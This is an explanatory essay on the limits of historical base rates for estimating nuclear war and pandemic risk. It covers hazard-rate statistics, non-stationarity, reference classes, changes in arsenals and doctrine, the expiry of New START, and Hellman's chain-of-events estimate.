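# Changing nuclear and pandemic hazards and the limits of historical base rates

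## What does a historical base rate assume?

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war or a great pandemic usually start from history. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, World War II, and only a handful of pandemics, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, have killed tens of millions of people. An analyst divides such a count by the number of years it covers and uses the resulting rate as a forecast. This assumes that the conditions that produce these events are similar now to what they were in the past. Arsenals, the number of nuclear-armed states, air travel, medicine and laboratory biology have all changed, so the historical rate may no longer apply.

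Writers on catastrophic risk often contrast frequency-anchored estimates, which start from counts of past events and adjust them, with argument-driven estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The AI estimates rest on reasoning about how a catastrophe that has not yet happened could occur. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no suitable set of past cases for extinction caused by AI. If nuclear and pandemic estimates also rely heavily on judgement, they differ less from AI estimates than the contrast implies.

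### Rates, records and exposure

The hazard rate, λ, is the expected number of events per unit of time under the conditions of that time. Analysts don't observe it directly, but they can compute a base rate, which is the number of past events divided by the period, or other exposure, over which those events were counted. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) counted one nuclear war in 72 years, a base rate of about 1.4% a year, but argued that this is a poor guide to the present hazard rate.

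A historical rate of one event in 72 years would be an imprecise guide even if nothing had changed. The usual 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so a constant hazard could be anywhere from roughly 0.035% to 7.7% a year.

Exposure is the quantity over which one counts events, and it need not be years alone. It makes more sense to count laboratory accidents per laboratory-year, and perhaps wars between nuclear powers per pair of rival nuclear states. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) counts accidents in civil nuclear power per reactor in operation, because the number of reactors grew sharply until 1990 and then levelled off. It estimates the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. A well-chosen exposure can account for some of the change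 in a hazard. If the number of laboratories doubles and each is as careful as before, the yearly hazard doubles but the rate per laboratory-year stays the same.

A process is stationary if its hazard rate and the distribution of its event sizes do not change over time, and non-stationary if either does. In *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, a review of research on floods, droughts and storms, Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) stress that a stationary series still fluctuates, and that a run of bad decades can come from chance alone. Stationarity is a very common assumption. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all treat older measurements as draws from the same distribution as current ones.

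### From a rate to a probability

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of at least one event in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

The formula can be derived by dividing the period into many short slices. In a slice of length Δ, the chance that nothing happens is about 1 − λΔ. If the slices are independent, the chance that nothing happens in any of them is the product of these terms, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the formula. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with a rate of 0.1 a year, which yields a 9.5% chance of at least one event in a year and 63% in a decade. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1, but when the rate is low the yearly figures are nearly equal, so much of the literature on nuclear war calls the rate an "annual probability".

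When the hazard changes, each slice has its own rate λ(s), and the same multiplication gives

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(s)ds)

where the integral runs over the forecast period. Hydrologists work with the same kind of process. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (2025), for instance, models the number of times a quantity passes a high threshold with a rate λ(t) that varies through the years.

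In the second formula, the forecast depends only on the area under the hazard curve between now and the end of the forecast period. A historical count is evidence about the area under an earlier part of the curve. Multiplying a historical base rate by 20 years to get a forecast therefore assumes that the average hazard over the next 20 years will be the same as it was over the period the count covers.

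Suppose a hazard is 2% a year for 40 years, then falls to 0.5% a year for the next 40. The expected number of events over the 80 years is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If one event occurred, the base rate is 1/80, or 1.25% a year, which equals the true average. At that rate, the probability of at least one event in the next 20 years is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. At the present rate of 0.5%, it is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The base-rate forecast is more than twice as high as it should be, even though the count of events is correct.

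If the order is reversed, so that the hazard was 0.5% first and is 2% today, the average is still 1.25% and the forecast still 22%, but the true figure is 33%. To reflect present conditions, the analyst would have to multiply the base rate by an adjustment factor of 0.4 in the original case and 1.6 in the reversed case. The total count doesn't help to tell the two cases apart, and the date of the event helps only a little, because it falls in the more dangerous half four times out of five if the hazard changed as described and half the time if the hazard never changed.

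### How hazards change

Different kinds of change in a hazard need different corrections. When the change is gradual, an average over the whole record lags behind the present. Wheatley and colleagues object to a running average in earlier work on reactor accidents because the rate had been falling, so the average overstated it for recent years. A sudden change, such as a new dam on a river, splits the record in two. Wheatley and colleagues fitted one smooth decline to the reactor data for 1970 to 2014, and then separate curves for the years before and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The separate curves did better, even after a statistical penalty for their extra parameters.

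Some hazards instead rise and fall with a measurable condition. In Baum and colleagues' account of nuclear war, high tension between states makes crises and certain kinds of false alarm more frequent, and makes leaders more likely to act on them. An average over calm and tense years therefore doesn't describe the risk in either, and forecasting the risk requires forecasting the tension.

A change in how events are recorded can also be mistaken for a change in the hazard. The long rainfall series for England and Wales shows winters getting wetter since the early nineteenth century. Slater and colleagues cite work that attributes this trend to the instruments. Gauges tend to miss falling snow, early winters were colder and snowier, and the gauges used before the mid-1860s were not of a standard design. Reconstructions that correct for this show no trend. The same mistake is possible with any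 old record in which observers missed smaller events or events in remote places.

The frequency and severity of events can change in opposite directions. In data on reactor accidents up to 2014, the rate fell, and so did the median loss among accidents above the $20 million threshold, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million after. But the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues describe the later losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of events larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and they estimate α at about 0.55. At that value, a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times as rare. The 2011 Fukushima accident alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database. They suggest that better safety engineering may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional enormous ones. They also think it plausible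 that the industry reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979, which would lower the median by itself.

For catastrophes, the useful quantity is the exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a given size occurs within a year. If events occur at a rate of λ per year and a share S(x) of them reach size x, this probability is 1 − exp(−λS(x)), and its inverse is the recurrence time in years. If safety measures halve λ but the share of events that reach catastrophic size triples, the rate of catastrophes rises by half, even though the falling number of events looks like an improvement.

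### Which past cases count

To calculate a base rate, an analyst first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to the present one. For nuclear war, counting every year since 1945 gives one event, the Second World War. But the United States built the bomb during that war and used it when no other country had one, which Baum and colleagues give as a reason to doubt that the case tells us much about the current rate. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, gives no events. The base rate is then zero, which is not a credible estimate, and the record hardly constrains the true rate. Even with a constant hazard of 3.9% a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of going 77 years without a nuclear war.

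A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. In the invented example, an analyst who somehow knew that the hazard had changed at year 40 could discard the first half of the record, but would then have an 82% chance of finding no events in the remaining years. Widening the class to include precursor events, which are crises and false alarms that could have led to catastrophe but did not, adds many cases because these events are far more common than wars. Baum and colleagues assembled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. Estimating a rate of war from such incidents also requires the probability that each would have escalated, which cannot be determined from their number alone.

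Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that the main rivals to the frequency interpretation of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the view that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief, though many treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal degree of belief.

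How much the choice of reference class matters depends on the data. For car insurance, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, the choice of past dataset might shift a risk estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. At the other extreme, Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) gives starting probabilities for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them. Where the data are thin, neither a count nor a tested model settles the choice of class, so it is a matter of judgement on which informed people may differ.

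Some nuclear engineers take this narrowing so far that they see no fixed frame within which to gather statistics. Operators redesign plants after every serious accident, so no two accidents happen to quite the same system. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers have long priced the risks of firms that change and learn, and that regularities persist despite the learning. That answer is fair for a database of 174 accidents but much less reassuring for a record of one event.

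### Letting the numbers move

Fields with longer records have a more formal way to handle change, using extreme-value statistics, the study of the largest values in a series. Its standard tool, the generalised extreme value distribution, describes the maximum in each block of time, usually a year. The distribution's three parameters are location (where the yearly maxima tend to lie), scale (how widely they spread) and shape (how heavy the tail is).

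Thomas, Lemaitre and colleagues (2016), in *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health*, fitted this distribution to deaths from pneumonia and influenza in France, using the worst eight weeks in each of 32 years. They estimated that the highest value on record, 12 deaths per 100,000 people, would be exceeded about once every 30 years, a yearly chance of about 3%. They put the yearly chance of exceeding 24 per 100,000 at 0.01%. But 32 maxima are too few to estimate the tail precisely. The 95% interval for the shape parameter ran from −0.36 to 0.37, around an estimate of almost zero. Moving the shape parameter to the top of that interval, while holding the other two parameters fixed, raises the 0.01% to about 1.7%.

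That model is stationary. In the non-stationary version, a parameter θ varies with time or conditions, most simply as θ(t) = a + b·x(t), where x might be the calendar year or a climate index. Slater and colleagues apply this to more than a century of floods on the River Ouse in Yorkshire. When location and scale depend on the year, the flood with a recurrence time of 50 years is about 50% larger in 2018 than in 1900. The size of a "50-year flood" therefore depends on the year for which it is calculated, and *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) gives separate 100-year values for 2025 and 2125.

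Each such b must be estimated from the same data, which makes the estimated rate less certain. Suppose 100 events are spread evenly over an 80-year record. If the rate is constant, the standard error of its estimate is about 10%. If the logarithm of the rate can instead rise or fall in a straight line, one of the forms that Wheatley and colleagues used for reactors, uncertainty about the slope adds a term that grows with distance from the middle of the record. The standard error doubles to about 20% for the rate at the end of the record, which is today's rate, and reaches about 28% for the rate 20 years later. These are large-sample approximations for a nearly flat trend. They break down with only one event, or five, and the data are then compatible with almost any slope.

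Restricting how a model's parameters can change over time can also produce estimates that are wrong but look precise. Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018), in *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models*, simulated an epidemic whose transmission rate followed two overlapping cycles, then tried to recover that rate from the case counts. A model that allowed only one cycle had a typical error of 0.26, against 0.05 for the correct model, yet its estimates had the same narrow spread. A flexible model that let the rate wander had an error of 0.08, but the spread of its estimates was more than four times as wide.

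Specialists disagree about when to use non-stationary models, whose parameters change over time. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) treats them as essential for credible estimates of extreme waves. But in *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025), letting the shape parameter vary over time made the rainfall model slightly worse. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reworked three published examples from American rivers and concluded that a non-stationary model needs a well-defined mechanism behind it, supported by evidence beyond the data series itself. Without one, they prefer a stationary model with an honest account of its uncertainty. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, similarly argue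 that if we know how a driver has evolved, such as the share of a river basin that is built over, we should model the change, and otherwise treat the driver as random.

Nuclear war and pandemics fit this rule badly. The drivers are often well documented, such as how many states have nuclear weapons or how many people fly. But there are too few events to estimate the coefficient b, the amount by which each driver changes the hazard. A fitted curve also can't cover hazards of a new type. Thomas and colleagues say that their method cannot predict extreme events that differ in nature from those already observed, and they give the death toll of an H5N1 bird flu pandemic as one example.

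## How have weapons, states and doctrines changed the risk of nuclear war?

Changes in nuclear weapons, in who owns them and in the plans for using them can alter how often nuclear wars start, how destructive they are, or both. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, compares the world's arsenals to a machine with two knobs, one for explosive power and one for the chance that it goes off in a given year. Analysts can reconstruct past explosive power fairly well, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of war, so claims about it rest mostly on arguments about how wars start.

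Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, observes that supporters of rapid disarmament stress how much worse nuclear weapons make a war, while opponents stress that deterrence makes major wars rarer. Both could be right, in which case the question is which effect is larger. Baum once concluded that the severity of a nuclear winter settled the matter in favour of rapid disarmament, but later wrote that he was no longer convinced by his own analysis.

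### Warheads

Tegmark puts the peak of the world's arsenals at around 63,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and the Federation of American Scientists puts it at about 70,000 in 1986. By the mid-2010s the total had fallen to around 16,000. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate 12,187 warheads for January 2026, about four-fifths below either peak.

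About 9,745 of those warheads are in military stockpiles and usable, and most of the rest are retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 are on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert. The world total still falls each year only because Russia and the United States keep dismantling retired warheads. The estimated usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in 2025, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years, as dismantlement slows and new deployments speed up (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

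China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Los Angeles Times, in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), put it at 200 warheads in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda now estimate 620. They think China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Even if China has 1,000 warheads in 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now. France ordered an increase in its arsenal in March 2026, and Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260.

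The cuts in nuclear arsenals since the 1980s affect how severe a nuclear war would be more clearly than how likely one is to start. Smaller arsenals do make some causes of war less likely, because there are fewer weapons for someone to mishandle, steal or fire without authority. But a leader needs only one weapon to start a nuclear war, and the decision to use it may depend more on whether the leader expects to lose the weapons by waiting than on how many there are.

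Suppose two rivals each keep 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and that it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. Now suppose both sides cut to five missiles with ten warheads each. Each side has half as many warheads, but a single missile can destroy all five on the other side, so both have a much stronger reason to fire first in a crisis.

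Missiles like these carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate in flight and head for different targets. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have MIRVs, India has recently fielded a missile that can carry them, and Pakistan and North Korea are working on them. Better accuracy adds to the problem. Tegmark argues that mutual deterrence worked well when missiles were accurate enough to hit a city but not a silo, because a first strike then achieved little.

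Fewer warheads would make the largest possible war less destructive, but it is hard to say by how much. Tegmark cites a climate simulation in which a full war between the United States and Russia sends 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper troposphere, making summers about 20°C colder for two years in much of the main farmland of North America, Europe, Russia and China. He thinks 200 weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophic global cold spell. If he is right, the cuts since the 1980s protect people far from the targets much less than the fall in warhead numbers suggests. He acknowledges that how much smoke there would be and how high it would rise are uncertain.

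### States and pairs

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and one other state has given them up. With n nuclear states, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that could face each other, so nine states form 36 pairs.

| State | Entry | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Nuclear states afterwards | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 2 | 1 |
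| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 4 | 6 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 5 | 10 |
| Israel | about 1967, never declared | 90 | 6 | 15 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 7 | 21 |
| South Africa | about 1979 | none | 8 | 28 |
| South Africa's exit | by 1991 | none | 7 | 21 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 8 | 28 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 9 | 36 |

Most of these dates mark a first test, and some are debatable. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and did not test again until 1998. Pakistan could probably have built a bomb by the late 1980s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed the programme in 1993. The table leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. They had sent all of them to Russia by 1996.

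Using all 36 pairs as the exposure would overstate the change, because most of them have no quarrel. The United States, Britain and France are allies, and France and India have no obvious dispute. One could reasonably list seven pairs with a live military rivalry: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, Britain and France with Russia, and India with Pakistan and China. Another analyst might leave out Britain and France, on the grounds that they would fight Russia only alongside the United States. The list also changes over time. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, but Russia and China are now close partners.

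Counting pairs of nuclear-armed rivals also leaves out wars against states without nuclear weapons, although the only nuclear attacks so far, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, happened in such a war. And it treats each rivalry as separate, when they affect one another. India's newer missiles can reach China, but Pakistan has to worry about them too. In the United States, supporters of larger deployments point to China's growing arsenal, and Russia would have to take account of any American increase.

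A new nuclear state can change the typical size of a nuclear war as well as its likelihood. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, compared with about 8,100 for the United States and Russia. If more states acquire small arsenals, nuclear wars could become more frequent but smaller on average. However, if Tegmark is right about the climate effects, even 360 warheads could cause a global disaster.

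Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether proliferation raises the chance of war. In a 1981 model that Baum summarises, the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito allow that it could raise or lower that chance. A new nuclear state might start a war or deter one. The existing powers might also hold back, for fear that a nuclear state that stayed out of the fighting would dominate the world afterwards. The model is theoretical, and they did not try to estimate the size of these effects.

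The best-known version of this dispute is between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing. He thought the damage from a nuclear war would be so obvious that even reckless leaders would become careful, and that a small force able to survive an attack would be enough to deter one. Sagan replied that military organisations, with their own routines and interests, control the weapons in practice. They may favour preventive war, fail to protect their forces unless civilians make them do so, and have accidents.

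Sagan and Waltz disagree mainly about whether a nuclear state behaves like a single cautious decision-maker, and South Asia offers evidence for both sides. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan's side argues that the war shows nuclear weapons did not make Pakistan's army cautious, while Waltz's side can reply that the war stayed small.

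### Doctrine and control

In the 1950s the United States relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional attack with a large nuclear strike. Under this doctrine, any war in Europe could quickly have become a large nuclear war. The threat became hard to believe once Soviet bombs could reach American cities, and in the 1960s the United States and its allies adopted a range of smaller responses.

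By then the superpowers were also building secure second-strike forces, weapons that could survive an attack and guarantee retaliation. Missile submarines are the main example because they are hard to find. They reduce both the incentive to strike first and the fear of losing one's own weapons. But Kristensen and Korda note that modern submarine missiles can have the opposite effect if they are close to a rival's coast. Tegmark puts their flight time to most missile silos at 7 to 13 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for a Soviet land-based missile in a 1985 calculation cited in Baum's review.

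Short flight times are one reason for launch on warning, the policy of firing when sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. According to Baum, keeping missiles on high alert makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, which strengthens deterrence, but also makes the missiles easier to launch by accident or without authority. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false alarm that American missiles were on their way and chose not to report it as an attack.

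Around the same time, the mathematician Bernard Bereanu modelled nuclear risk by assuming that false alarms arrive at random, missiles keep getting faster, and a state launches whenever it can't resolve an alarm in time. He concluded that nuclear war would eventually happen with probability 1. Any constant hazard above zero also makes war certain over an unlimited period, so the result is less striking than it looks. Baum also disputes the assumptions, because warning systems may have improved, missile speeds have barely changed, and people like Petrov have declined to act on alarms.

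Other controls more clearly reduce the risk. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered that American nuclear weapons in Europe be fitted with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. They make unauthorised use less likely, but could block an authorised order if communications fail. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours. A hotline can help leaders avoid starting a war by mistake, and perhaps stop one early, if they respond and believe each other's messages.

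There is much less agreement about low-yield weapons, which are less explosive. In *F-35s and new missiles*, Górski interviewed Artur Kacprzyk, a nuclear deterrence analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, who explained the American case for them. A country losing a conventional war might fire a few nuclear weapons and threaten to fire more unless its opponent gives in. If the United States could answer only with a huge strike, which would invite one in return, the threat might work. Precise, limited options are meant to make the threat fail and so discourage the first strike. Critics worry that leaders will be more willing to use smaller weapons, and that the other side will not recognise a limited strike as limited. A war with such weapons could be far less destructive only if it did not escalate, and there is no precedent to show whether it would.

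Dual-capable missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a country under attack can't tell which kind is coming, and an attacker aiming at conventional missiles may destroy nuclear ones by mistake. Five states have such missiles in service. Russia has fired one type, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026.

Cyber attacks are another way a conventional conflict could affect nuclear forces. An intruder could blind a warning system or feed it false data, and a state that found spies in its command network might think they were preparing a first strike. There is little public evidence on how exposed these systems are. Kristensen and Korda say artificial intelligence now contributes to many of them, though analysts assume it mostly does supporting work such as maintenance and monitoring. Tegmark worries that a computer in Petrov's place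 would have followed the protocol.

Official doctrine has moved towards wider use of nuclear weapons. Russia's revision of November 2024 appeared to expand the circumstances in which it might use them, and Kristensen and Korda link the new wording to the war in Ukraine. The United States published no new review of its nuclear posture in 2025. China and India have traditionally stored warheads apart from their missiles, but both may now keep a few on operational forces. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, a summary of the chapter, concludes that several states are giving nuclear weapons a larger role and lowering the threshold for using them. The hazard may not have risen to the same degree, because governments publish doctrine partly to frighten opponents, and some of it may be bluff.

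### The end of treaty limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than fifty years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Both countries can now deploy more warheads fairly quickly by loading more onto each missile. SIPRI expects both to do so in the years ahead, which would increase the potential size of a nuclear war.

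The treaty's expiry has a less direct effect on the risk that a nuclear war starts. Inspections and data exchanges had let each side check the other's weapons, and without them military planners may assume the worst. But inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), checks under the treaty had been largely dormant since Russia halted the data exchanges in 2023. American officials also argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China was free to build. Outside analysts lost a useful source of official figures when the treaty expired, so the conditions on which any adjusted estimate depends are now harder to measure.

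Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not accept and called for a new treaty that included China. Beijing refused, while Russia wanted any wider deal to cover Britain and France. In February, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had lapsed in 2021, and to start arms control talks soon. DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) that nearly eight months later the Kremlin was still complaining that the talks should already have begun. In May, a review conference of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

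On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms control negotiations. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* adds that Xi called for open lines of communication and ways to manage crises. If the three countries set these up, they could lower the chance of war by mistake even without reducing their arsenals.

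### Recent confrontations

Nuclear states have also been fighting more openly. The summary of SIPRI's yearbook (2026) lists six armed conflicts between states in 2025, four of which involved at least one nuclear power. Pakistan fought Afghanistan; Israel and the United States fought Iran; and Russia and North Korea fought Ukraine. The fourth, a clash between India and Pakistan in May, was the only one in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

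In that clash, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took steps to keep the conflict conventional, but Kristensen and Korda think it left a serious risk of rapid escalation in the region. The same year, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles, reducing the fleet from about 67 to about 60. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them.

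In these cases, leaders kept control even when an enemy hit parts of their nuclear forces, which suggests that deterrence is sturdier than many people feared. But such attacks were once close to unthinkable, and each one that passes without a nuclear response may make the next more likely.

| Change | Likely effect on onset | Likely effect on severity | How contested is the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
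| Fewer warheads since the 1980s | Fewer accidents, otherwise unclear | Lower | Little for severity, though the amount is disputed |
| Growth in China and smaller arsenals | Lower if forces become harder to destroy, higher if rivals race | Higher | Strongly for onset |
| More nuclear states | More rivalries, but also more deterrence | More possible wars between small arsenals | Strongly, as between Waltz and Sagan |
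| MIRVs and accurate missiles | Higher | Higher | Little |
| Missile submarines | Lower, except close to a rival's coast | Retaliation becomes more certain | Somewhat |
| High alert and launch on warning | Lower for deliberate attack, higher for accidents | Higher | Strongly |
| Weapon locks | Lower | Little | Little |
| Hotlines | Lower | Lower if leaders can stop a war early | Little, though their value in a crisis is uncertain |
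| Low-yield weapons and limited options | Unclear | Lower if the war stays limited | Strongly |
| Dual-capable missiles | Higher | Higher if a conventional war turns nuclear | Little |
| Cyber attacks and AI in command systems | Probably higher | Unclear | Somewhat, with little public evidence |
| Wider declared grounds for use | Higher, unless the threat deters | Unclear | Strongly |
| End of New START's limits | Probably higher | Higher once deployments grow | Somewhat, and American officials saw little value in an extension |

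## How do estimators adjust nuclear history to the present?

Analysts who estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war have to put numbers on changes in weapons, states and doctrines. Some use the count of past wars and change only the period or the exposure. Others model chains of events that could lead to war, and rely on opinion for the steps that have never occurred. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.1% and 2% a year, but similar estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. It helps to ask which inputs the analyst counted from records that others can check, and which the analyst estimated by judgment.

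### The raw count

States have used nuclear weapons in one war in about 81 years, a base rate of 1.2% a year. Both numbers are counts, but applying the rate today requires a judgement that 1945 is an example of what could happen now. Baum and colleagues reject that judgement, partly because only the United States had the weapon then and because tension between states changes from year to year. Their other reasons are that crises that nearly led to nuclear war suggest a higher rate than the count does, and that a large enough nuclear war would have killed most of the people who might now be counting, so the people alive to count would see few nuclear wars even if the danger had been high.

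The American monopoly is a reason to think the present rate is below 1.2%, while the near misses and the survivors' viewpoint are reasons to think it is above. Baum and colleagues don't try to work out which effect is larger, and they offer no corrected figure.

### Choosing a different period

An obvious adjustment is to start the count in 1949, which leaves zero events. Statisticians often handle a zero count with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for a rate about which they know nothing else. After k events in T years, the average estimate of the annual rate is (k + 0.5)/T. With no events it is 0.5/T, which is equivalent to counting half an event. The 0.5 is a convention rather than data, and another common prior gives 1/T, which is twice as high.

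For the 77 years since 1949, 0.5/T is 0.65% a year. An analyst who thinks the Cold War is a poor guide to the present might start in 1991, which leaves 35 years and gives 1.4%. Someone who sees Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as the start of a new era would get about 10%.

No nuclear war happened in any of these periods, so the estimate rises only because the analyst has discarded years without one. It would rise by the same amount if the discarded years had been far more dangerous than the rest. An analyst who starts the record in 1991 because the world became safer that year therefore gets an estimate more than twice as high. The shorter record is weaker evidence, so the 95% upper limit on a constant annual rate rises from 3.9% to 8.6%. One compromise is to count each Cold War year as half a year, which gives an estimate of 0.9%, though the choice of weight is also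 a judgement.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out some high estimates of the annual risk. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, calculates that a constant risk of 7% a year would have produced a 99% chance of war over 70 years. But the absence of war is weak evidence about lower rates. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is 93% if the rate is 0.1% a year and 46% if it is 1%, so that outcome is only about twice as likely at the lower rate.

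### Counting pairs of states

An analyst can also add up the years each pair of nuclear states has existed, instead of counting calendar years, then divide half an event by that total and multiply by the number of pairs today. The table applies this method up to 2026, using the dates when states acquired nuclear weapons.

| Pairs that count | Pair-years since 1949 | Pairs today | Estimate a year |
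|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of nuclear states | 1,718 | 36 | 1.05% |
| Seven live rivalries | 379 | 7 | 0.92% |
| The same, without Britain and France | 239 | 5 | 1.05% |
| United States and Russia | 77 | 1 | 0.65% |
| India with Pakistan and with China | 80 | 2 | 1.25% |

The estimates for the broader groups are higher than 0.65% because there are more pairs now than there have been on average since 1949. For all pairs, the average was about 22 and the current number is 36, so the adjustment factor is 36/22, or about 1.6.

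The last row contradicts the first, since a war between India and one of two neighbours can't be more likely than a war between any two nuclear states. This happens because the analyst adds half an event to each group, however small. With so little data, this convention affects the result more than the history does.

The method also treats every pair of rivals as equally dangerous. If war between the United States and Russia is six times as likely in a given year as war between any other pair, the estimate for the seven rivalries falls from 0.92% to 0.79%. The Soviet Union and China were rivals for about 25 years after China's first test, and adding those years to the original calculation lowers the estimate from 0.92% to 0.87%. Estimators can take the dates from the historical record, but they have to use judgment to choose the rivals and the weights.

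### Hellman's chain of events

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published an estimate based on precursor events in 2008. He explains it step by step in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students. He considered a single route to full-scale war between the United States and Russia, a crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers:

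λ = 0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.02% to 0.5% a year

The 0.06 is the yearly rate of events that could have set off such a crisis. Hellman found three in the 50 years from 1960: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, in 1962, which gives the 0.33.

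These two terms come from the historical record, although Hellman had to decide which events belonged on the list. The number of possible triggers he counted doesn't change the product, because it cancels out. With three triggers, the product is 3/50 × 1/3, which is one Cuban crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. With six, it would still be 2%. Because this rate is based on a single crisis, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should have used ranges for these terms too.

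He considered whether the one-in-three chance still applied. Leaders might have learned from 1962, which would make that figure too high, but the two later triggers suggested that they hadn't learned enough. He judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out. The first two terms therefore come from historical counts, but applying them to the present depends on a judgement that little has changed.

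The remaining terms are the chance that a crisis leads to any use of nuclear weapons, and the chance that first use grows into full-scale war. No record exists for either, so Hellman based his estimate for first use on the recollections of participants in the 1962 crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought they were about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the president's advisers had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and had barely considered that Soviet troops in Cuba might have battlefield nuclear weapons. His argument is reasonable, but keeping Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the final range to 0.002%.

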